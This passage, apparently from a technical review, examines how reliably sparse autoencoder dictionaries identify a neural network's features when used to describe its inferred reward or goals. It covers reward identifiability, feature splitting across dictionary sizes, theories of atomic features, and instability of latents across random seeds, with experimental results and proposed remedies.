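Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, a slightly wrong policy can lead to a very wrong reward. A very weak reward and its exact opposite both produce nearly random behaviour, so a small error in the estimated probabilities can reverse the inferred reward. Requiring every reward to have the same overall size does not prevent this, because a large shaping term can supply the size without affecting behaviour.

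These worst cases show that some badly wrong rewards fit, not that an algorithm would usually return one. A potential of 1,000 gives weights of 900 and −999, but with almost any penalty, an algorithm would choose 1, 0 and 1 instead. Fits to single choices with no later consequences, such as the task preferences that Gilg and colleagues measured, have no discount rate to get wrong and no later states to shape. The results matter most when inferring the goals of agents that act over many steps, where they are a good reason to distrust a reward supported only by its fit.

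Skalse and Abate suggest that the fitted reward will probably be close to the true one if the true reward is probably simple, the algorithm looks for simple rewards, and the model of behaviour is robust among simple rewards. When the reward is expressed in latents, however, its simplicity depends on the dictionary, as the example of colours and shapes showed. An investigator would therefore need a reason to think that the dictionary divides up the world as the network does before using simplicity as evidence about the network.

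## Dictionary size: features that split, combine or persist

*Towards monosemanticity* provided early evidence of how latents change with dictionary size. Anthropic decomposed one layer of a small language model several times, using dictionaries of different sizes. The dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third was active on base64 that encodes readable text, which wasn't obvious until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a fragment that decodes to six spaces. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents. Anthropic called this phenomenon feature splitting.

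The narrower latents corresponded to differences in the network's predictions. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and two digits in a row normally form a single token, so a token made of digits is seldom followed by another. The latent for digits promoted digits as the next token much less than the latent for letters did. Similarly, a broad latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose promoted words like "denominator", while a narrower one for machine-learning text promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

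Anthropic's researchers suggested that small dictionaries might summarise a network's features, but they also found that latents at one dictionary size could both split and merge to form the latents at the next, a more complicated pattern than a tree. If splitting always produced a tree, we could read a weight on a broad latent as a rough average of the weights on its branches, and a goal stated over a small dictionary would summarise the same goal stated over a large one.

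A different effect appeared the following year. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. A larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. In this case the larger dictionary had added something, where the base64 latents had only divided up what was already there. (Nominal size overstates the growth, since 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, against 2 per cent in the smallest.)

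### Stitching one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues devised a method called SAE stitching to separate the two effects. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so an experimenter can add the term for a latent from a large dictionary to a small dictionary's sum and measure how the reconstruction error changes. The error falls if the latent carries information that the small dictionary lacks, and rises if the small dictionary already represents that information, because the sum then counts it twice.

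Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so for each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one, measured by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). In GPT-2 Small, adding latents whose best similarity was below 0.7, which they called novel latents, tended to reduce the error, while adding those above 0.7, which they called reconstruction latents, tended to increase it.

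Stitching then converts the small dictionary into the large one in two stages. The first stage adds the novel latents one at a time. The second links every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeds the threshold. It then swaps each connected group as a whole, replacing the small dictionary's latents with the large dictionary's. Swapping almost always reduced the number of latents active on an input.

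Leask and colleagues applied this to their GPT-2 dictionaries. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10 per cent, roughly half the improvement from switching to the larger dictionary. They found the same pattern in two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, though the dividing line there was a similarity of 0.4.

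Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and a reward fitted over one may have no term for something the network represents. The largest GPT-2 dictionary was probably incomplete too, because the last doubling in size still reduced the mean squared error from 1.21 to 1.14. The smallest dictionary had an error of 2.72. Retraining alone does not explain the missing counterparts, because when Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a match above 0.7.

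The remaining 879 latents in the dictionary of 1,536 outnumber the 768 latents they resemble, so some of them must share a nearest counterpart, as expected if features split. Other latents in the larger dictionaries were each similar to several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that training had combined features as well as split them.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested for combination by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are another SAE's decoder directions instead of a network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It learned 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each original latent.

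A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check these interpretations, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

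The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. So the parts of a large dictionary's "Einstein" latent are close to separate latents in a small dictionary. The sparsity penalty favors combining them, since one active latent for "Einstein" is penalized less than several for its parts.

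These results are good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but weaker evidence that they are nothing more than their parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining variance could include a component specific to Einstein, or it could be structure that 2,304 meta-latents were too few to capture.

The unexplained part matters when a reward is projected onto the latents. Write a latent's decoder direction as $d = \sum_j c_j g_j + \epsilon$, where the $g_j$ are the meta-latents' directions, the $c_j$ are their strengths and $\epsilon$ is the leftover. If the reward is linear in the activation with direction $u$, the latent's weight is

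$$u \cdot d = \sum_j c_j\,(u \cdot g_j) + u \cdot \epsilon$$

A large weight on "Einstein" might come from a preference for scientists, for famous people, or for whatever the named pieces leave out. The unexplained part is typically almost as large as the explained part, since it makes up 45 per cent of the variance, so nobody can work out the weight from the named pieces alone.

### A theory of atomic features

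Leask and colleagues concluded that training larger SAEs was unlikely to produce a canonical set of units. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue nearly the opposite. They assume atomic features exist, predict what SAEs of different sizes should learn if so, and test those predictions.

They assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of atomic directions, $x = A\,z(x)$. The $M$ columns of $A$ are the directions, and $z(x)$ lists their strengths, with no negative entries and at most $K$ nonzero ones. They also require that no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out, so that the strengths can be recovered from the activation. Formally, there is a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries.

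The uniqueness theorem also requires richness: for every choice of $K$ atoms, there must be inputs that use only those atoms, with strengths varied enough that the inputs don't all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly uses at least $K$ latents on some input. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, it uses at least $2K$ on some input. If it has the same $M$ and $K$, it is the original dictionary in a different order. The theorem does not rule out alternatives that have more than $M$ latents and use $K$ or more at a time.

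The richness condition is hard to meet. The world of coloured shapes does not meet it, because no object is both red and blue and the strengths of "blue" and "square" never vary separately. Nine composite latents, with one active at a time, can therefore reproduce what would otherwise take six latents with two active at a time. Real text also has many families of mutually exclusive features, such as the days of the week or the language of a sentence.

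Nobody knows $M$ for a real network, and any SAE is likely to be too small. So Peng and colleagues proved a further result, the recovery principle, about dictionaries with $m < M$ latents that reconstruct only approximately. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. The SAE recovers atom $i$, in both its direction and the inputs that activate it, whenever

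$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. In words, an atom is recovered if it is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. As the dictionary grows, that combined frequency shrinks and the list of recovered atoms gets longer, starting with the most common.

The principle assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active latents, $K$, and that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Whenever one atom is active, every other atom must have some minimum chance of being inactive, because two atoms that always appeared together could not be told apart. The strengths of the active atoms must also be spread over their whole range.

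The guarantee is numerically weak. If the atoms' frequencies fall off as the inverse square of their rank, the guaranteed list grows only as the square root of $m$, so doubling the dictionary lengthens it by 41 per cent. The constant in the proof also exceeds $10^{2900}$ when $K = 32$, so the theorem guarantees essentially nothing at realistic sizes. SAEs in Peng and colleagues' simulations did recover far more atoms than guaranteed. The case for the theory depends on whether its qualitative predictions hold.

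A companion theorem covers hierarchies, in which a parent atom such as "caveat" is active whenever a child such as "medical caveat" is. A sufficiently large SAE should have separate latents for both, but here the theorem guarantees only when the latents are active and not which way they point. The reason is an identity that holds for any number $c \ge 0$:

$$z_p a_p + z_q a_q = (z_p + c z_q)\,a_p + z_q\,(a_q - c\,a_p)$$

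Here $p$ is the parent and $q$ the child. Both sides give the same activation, with two latents on each side, active on the same inputs as their counterparts. But if a linear reward has weight $w_p$ on the parent's direction and $w_q$ on the child's, its weight on the child's latent on the right is $w_q - c\,w_p$. That weight can therefore change sign, as the weight on medical caveats did when the dictionary changed, even if the SAE has found every member of the family.

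### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search. They used about 90 million of these vectors from each model for training. The number of active latents rose from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest.

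The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. The test of this prediction paired latents one to one between dictionaries, accepting a pair if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. A latent counted as persistent if it had a partner in every larger dictionary. For Gemini, the test also included second copies of three dictionaries, trained from another seed, to measure how many matches are lost when only the seed changes.

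| Dictionary size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched at the same size from another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70 per cent of the latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary had matches in each of five larger dictionaries. The share was lower for a 32,768-latent dictionary, even though its latents needed matches in only two larger ones. But retraining at that size with a new seed lost nearly as many matches as moving to larger dictionaries did, so dictionary size may not be the main cause of the instability there.

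Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 or more latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 per cent of the time. This is reassuring if a goal depends on everyday features such as length or politeness, but less so if a safety team is looking for a preference that depends on something rare in the SAE's training text.

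The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different text will share the atoms common to both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections, including one built from Wikipedia data and one that excluded it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of latents matched between pairs of collections. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gave a median match of 1 per cent and never more than 15 per cent. The SAEs were much more stable than this baseline, but in many comparisons most of their latents still depended on the choice of text.

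The most distinctive prediction concerns splitting. If a parent concept disappears as a dictionary grows, it should return when the dictionary grows further. Peng and colleagues tested this with word prefixes, places and biological species, where the true hierarchy is known. For each category, they looked for the single latent that best identified it. Average performance at every level of the hierarchies was best in the two largest dictionaries. (For cities, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no dictionary reliably identified the continent from the city's name alone.)

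The disappearance and return are clearest for words beginning with "a". The table shows the share of words with each two-letter prefix that activated the best latent for "begins with a" at three dictionary sizes.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with only one latent for all three learns a direction that is mostly "pet" and is active for every animal. With two latents, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active for pets in general. With three, it can represent pet, dog and cat separately. The directions in the dictionary of 2,048 fit this account. Its latent for "ab" was a blend of 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a", measured against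 the directions in the largest dictionary.

Allowing too few active latents can have the same effect as having too few latents, because representing "pet" and "dog" separately takes two active latents, while the blend takes one. When Peng and colleagues allowed the small dictionaries 128 active latents, the dip in the middle disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mainly from sparsity settings that are too strict, and dictionary size may contribute less than it first appeared to.

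### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the two groups asked different questions. Leask and colleagues found latents in the larger dictionary that had no counterpart in the smaller one, while Peng and colleagues found that most latents in the smaller dictionary had counterparts in the larger ones. Both findings can be true, since a dictionary of 1,536 latents could contain all 768 latents of a smaller one and still have 768 new ones. The recovery principle itself predicts that small dictionaries are incomplete.

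The matching threshold may also overstate persistence. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of equal length. A composite latent for "blue square" then has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, just above the threshold of 0.7. If a small dictionary has latents for three colours and three shapes, and a large one has only their nine combinations, each of the six can be matched to a different combination. The test would then count all six as persisting, although the large dictionary contains none of them.

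Most of the reported stability is real, because it remained when Peng and colleagues ran tests that were less likely to produce false matches. They matched latents by the correlation between their activations, again with a threshold of 0.7. In the toy world, if all nine combinations are equally common, "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5 and would not match. By this measure, 59.7 per cent of Gemini latents and 66.4 per cent of Nemotron latents persisted at size 4,096. For dictionaries trained on different text, they also counted only pairs in which neither latent had another possible match, and the result barely changed, at 25 to 57 per cent.

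The remaining disagreement is about whether composition goes away. The GPT-2 dictionaries in which Leask and colleagues found composites had roughly the same number of active latents at every size from 3,072 to 98,304. According to Peng and colleagues, holding that number fixed while the dictionary grows would produce composites. They suspect that the Claude dictionaries also contain composites. In those dictionaries, latents for San Francisco landmarks such as Alcatraz cluster around the Golden Gate Bridge latent, as they would if each contained a shared component for the city.

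Their own evidence that the blends separate comes from the prefix latents. The median similarity between different prefixes' directions fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one of 131,072. But the number of active latents also doubled between these dictionaries, so the comparison can't show how much of the change was due to size. A direct test would be to train large GPT-2 dictionaries with more active latents and see whether a meta-SAE still decomposes the "Einstein" latent.

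It is also uncertain whether results from embedding models apply to the networks whose goals people want to describe. An embedding summarises a finished text, whereas GPT-2 and the chat models in reward studies compute activations at each token as they choose the next one. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on these internal activations next. Until someone does, the most direct evidence about them comes from GPT-2 and Gemma, where the results are less encouraging.

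### Duplicates in large dictionaries

A larger dictionary may also use its extra latents to duplicate concepts it already covers. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the choice of size as a problem of granularity. If a layer represents some ideal number of concepts, a dictionary with fewer latents must miss some concepts or combine several in one latent. A dictionary with more latents must leave some unused or assign several to the same concept.

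They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and ranked the latents in each by dominance, the average share of an input's total activation that a latent contributes. To test how well a latent could be explained, they gave a language model a description of it and asked the model to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the latent. The model got the order right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest (chance is 17 per cent). This gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs. The difference in duplication was clearer, with the most dominant quarter in the median SAE having 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average. Latents counted as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a similarity above 0.7.

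Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for a form of duplication in which several latents write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents trained on the language model Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in total, but only 7 times together. But adding either latent's direction to the network's activations had nearly the same effect on the network's predictions.

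Sharding, in which an SAE divides one direction into several features by context, would make a goal look more varied than it is. The scorecard of Beigi and colleagues has eight terms about verbose elaboration, which might be eight distinct preferences or one sharded direction. Comparing the terms' decoder directions would help to determine which.

### One goal at two sizes

Suppose an investigator measures a reward of 2 for each of 1,000 answers that contain a caveat. A small dictionary has one latent for caveats. A larger one has only narrow latents, and each answer activates exactly one of them at strength 1. To predict the reward from the latents, the investigator chooses weights that minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty of 40 times the sum of the absolute weights. A latent active on $N$ answers then gets a weight of $2 - 20/N$, or zero if that is negative.

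| Latent | Answers | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Any caveat (small dictionary) | 1,000 | 1.98 |
| Legal caveat | 700 | 1.97 |
| Medical caveat | 200 | 1.90 |
| Financial caveat | 80 | 1.75 |
| Tax caveat | 15 | 0.67 |
| Aviation caveat | 5 | 0 |

The fitted reward changes little, averaging 1.98 over the 1,000 answers with the small dictionary and 1.91 with the large one. But the named terms change, because the small dictionary's single term for liking caveats becomes four terms of different strengths in the large one, even though the model values all caveats equally. Their ranking, from legal to tax, reflects how often each kind of caveat came up.

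Predictions remain accurate for common kinds of caveat but fail for rare ones. For a new aviation caveat, the small dictionary predicts 1.98 and the large one predicts 0. The 0 is uninformative because the large dictionary would give aviation caveats the same weight if the model disliked them, valuing them at −2. The small dictionary would do worse in that case, predicting 1.96.

The result changes if the larger dictionary keeps its broad latent alongside the narrow ones, as the largest dictionaries did for words beginning with "a". The penalty then puts all the weight on the broad latent, which gets 1.98 again, and the narrow ones get zero. Both the term and the prediction for aviation caveats carry over from the small dictionary. Before trusting a term, an investigator can look in the larger dictionary for a latent that has a similar direction and is active on the same range of inputs.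 A similar direction alone is not enough, because a latent for "begins with a" can keep most of its direction and still be inactive on three-quarters of the words that begin with "ab".

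## Random seeds: features that do not come back

The random seed sets an SAE's starting weights, and it can be changed while everything else about the training stays the same. Investigators can give reasons for a dictionary's size but not for a seed, so if two of them use different seeds and get different latents, and therefore rewards with different terms, neither can argue that their own seed was the right one.

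### Matching latents from two runs

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order. Shuffling them leaves the SAE's output unchanged, as long as each latent's encoder weights move with its decoder direction. A reward over the shuffled latents has the same weights in a new order. The 12th latent of one run may therefore be the 6,000th of another, even if both runs learned the same features. To compare runs fairly, researchers first have to match their latents.

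Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents across seeds. The algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine what each latent responds to. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7. They called the others orphans.

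Matches at a similarity of 0.7 are very unlikely to arise by chance, even though 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15 to a given direction. The similarities also fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Many later studies simply match each latent to the nearest decoder direction in the other dictionary, even if two latents share a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose found that dropping the one-to-one requirement hardly changed their results.

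### How many latents are shared

The first two SAEs had 32,768 latents each and were trained on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Training used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, with only the seed changed. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia to test whether each run finds a different part of one fixed set of features, in which case enough runs would find them all. On average, 35 per cent of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, TopK SAEs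 shared fewer latents than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

Many of the orphans had good labels. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that label scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting whether a text would activate it. The latent it was matched with in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better labels on average, but someone with only the first dictionary would have had no reason to doubt the citation latent.

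Some SAEs learn much more similar features across seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with just 15 latents on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to get a short list of the steps it takes, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the activations over each sentence of the model's reasoning. Across five seeds, 93 per cent of latents matched, with a mean similarity of 0.89. This SAE has far fewer latents than the activations have dimensions, so it can represent only the broadest patterns in the data, and averaging over sentences removes much of the detail about individual words. Peng and colleagues also found better agreement between seeds in smaller dictionaries. A description of a goal based on these 15 latents would therefore probably use nearly the same terms in every run, but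 it would be limited to those 15 terms.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Comparing two runs shows how many latents fail to reappear, but estimating how often a particular latent reappears takes many runs. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The fraction with a match, which estimates the latent's reappearance probability, averaged about 0.75.

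The average is also the share of latents we should expect to find again in one new run, so it can be compared with the 42 per cent for Pythia. It is much higher, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and the match ignored encoder directions. Reappearance rates varied widely between latents, with about 52 per cent stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs) and 10 per cent unstable (reappearing in at most 5 per cent). In a comparison of GPT-2 layers, 22 per cent of latents were unstable at layer 4 but only 3 per cent at layer 10.

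Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling patterns, such as words starting with "Div" or containing "wr", while stable ones more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" or words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. Using only the labels, GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable 88 per cent of the time.

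To find out how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the SAE's reconstruction and substituted the result for GPT-2's own activation. They measured how much less accurate the reconstruction became and how much worse GPT-2 was at predicting the next token. Unstable latents are active on fewer tokens (0.18 per cent, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones), so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely affected the reconstruction and made predictions only modestly worse, while removing the stable ones harmed both considerably more.

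Unstable latents still have some structure, however. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions their directions spread over, is roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, against about 620 for stable latents. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also captured a second run's unstable latents nearly as well as the second run's own main dimensions did. Unstable latents from different seeds seem to cover the same region of activation space but divide it up differently.

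A simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues showed how features could fail to reappear when the seed changes. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, so the set an SAE learns depends on the seed. Real networks might contain such regions if some concepts vary continuously in several dimensions.

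The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2. The real region is also broad. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction in GPT-2, so we learn little about a latent from knowing that it lies in the region.

If seeds divide up shared regions differently, some latents might appear to match only because they lie close to unrelated latents from another run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Pythia 70M by comparing when matched latents were active. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. So when a decoder direction reappears in another run, its latent usually responds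 to the same tokens.

As a control in the GPT-2 study, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of matching thresholds. Retraining with a new seed can therefore expose a meaningless dictionary that automatic tests of its labels might miss.

### Reconstruction converges first

The training loss does not reveal instability between seeds. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, until the average similarity of a latent to its nearest counterpart reached 0.73, about 2.4 times what random dictionaries would give. *Reconstruction Converges Before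 Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more extreme case, in which training looked finished while the similarity was within 1.5 per cent of the random baseline.

The pattern also appears in larger models. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructions were close to the reference after 5 million tokens, and usually very close after 25 million. The table gives the proportion of latents that counted as shared under Paulo and Belrose's strict definition.

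| Training tokens | BatchTopK, 16,000 latents | ReLU with L1 penalty, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

If a reward is linear in the activation, the fitted goal's values depend only on the reconstruction. Someone who stops training when the loss levels off may therefore get a goal with accurate values even though its terms depend almost entirely on the seed.

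Training for longer reduces the share of unstable features, but when Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 to 10 billion tokens, that share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

### Engineering the instability away

Seed dependence may result from poor training methods, in which case it is weak evidence about the networks themselves. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is achievable with the right design and training, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. The score is the average similarity of matched decoder directions, not the proportion of latents shared. They tried several settings for each design and kept the most consistent.

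Although the average doesn't show it, 1,320 of their 16,383 matched pairs (8 per cent) had a similarity below 0.34. A language model that compared the two labels in such pairs rated them mostly unrelated. That share is close to the unstable share in GPT-2, so the optimists and pessimists disagree more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. The rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts, while the most common had 0.96.

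The choice of SAE design matters too, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they compared several on the same layer of GPT-2.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 penalty nearly eliminates unstable latents but makes reconstruction worse. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the larger TopK setting but has a third as many unstable latents. Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent than L1. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), Paulo and Belrose have suggested that different numbers of dead latents, which never activate, may explain part of this conflict. If many latents are dead or nearly dead, they lower a dictionary's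 average consistency across seeds even when the active ones agree.

Dead latents also complicate the results of *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), which tried to make features more stable by penalising large encoder and decoder weights in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 70M. The proportion of live latents shared between runs rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, but roughly 90 per cent of latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by finding a suitable smaller dictionary, but they did not test whether an ordinary SAE of that size would do as well. Their starting figure was also unusually low. Lim and colleagues, who did not use this penalty and whose dictionary was half the size, found that 64 per cent of latents on the same layer of the same model had matches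 in both of two other runs.

Ordered SAEs rank the latents and train the first few to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, then do the same with progressively larger sets. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) tested them on Gemma 2 2B in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. The order of the latents was more similar across seeds. The highest-ranked latents were also more stable than in Matryoshka SAEs, which apply the same idea to a few large groups, but the full dictionary of 4,096 latents was less stable. A consistent order doesn't in itself help a fitted goal, because matching latents across seeds already handles relabelling. The added stability of the highest-ranked latents does help if the goal depends on them.

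Other remedies change how the SAE selects its active latents. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder and decoder directions can become nearly perpendicular, and such latents tend to be hard to interpret. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung prevent this by fixing the dot product of the two directions at one. This made dictionaries from different seeds more similar and nearly eliminated dead latents, without worsening reconstruction. They tested it on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, so its effect on larger models is unknown.

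Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder. For each activation, their method searches for the sparse combination of directions that reconstructs it best, and only then updates the directions. On four vision and language models, the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds was 17.6 per cent higher than the average for six SAE designs, and agreement on how strongly each latent was active improved by 35.9 per cent. The second improvement matters for a fitted reward, which multiplies each weight by the latent's activation strength. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that these strengths can differ between runs even when the dictionaries look fairly stable.

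The most direct remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 directions most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had slightly better labels. It did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. The method needed only a modest number of runs, but during the further training some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often, presumably because this improved reconstruction.

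### Dictionaries that started out the same

Brzozowski and Chung examined how the developers of archetypal SAEs tested them, and cast doubt on whether these SAEs solve the problem. Each decoder direction in an archetypal SAE must be a weighted average of cluster centres found beforehand in the data, with at most a small correction. The developers had reported much more stable dictionaries and credited this constraint.

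The runs they compared had different encoder weights and saw the data in different orders, but every run's decoder started at the same cluster centres, and the constraint kept it from moving far. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each run a random starting dictionary, archetypal SAEs on Pythia 160M converged more slowly than ordinary ones. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to its nearest counterpart (one minus the cosine similarity) was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

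In the opposite experiment, they gave ordinary TopK SAEs the shared starting point without the constraint. The distances below are averages over latents paired by the Hungarian algorithm.

| | Language model | Vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.200 | 0.433 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.170 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.112 | 0.068 |

The ordinary SAEs with a shared start agreed best, so the constraint was not needed for stability and even reduced it. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where they start apart and converge. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determined the result. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection also started from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers found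 it easy to match latents between layers.

### Whether agreement shows truth

Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds may learn similar latents because they recover the network's own features. But the runs also have the same training objective, usually the same text, and often the same text order, any of which could make the latents similar. Lim and colleagues point out that a shared order probably makes latents easier to match. Two investigators working separately would not share an order, so their latents might match less well than the published figures suggest.

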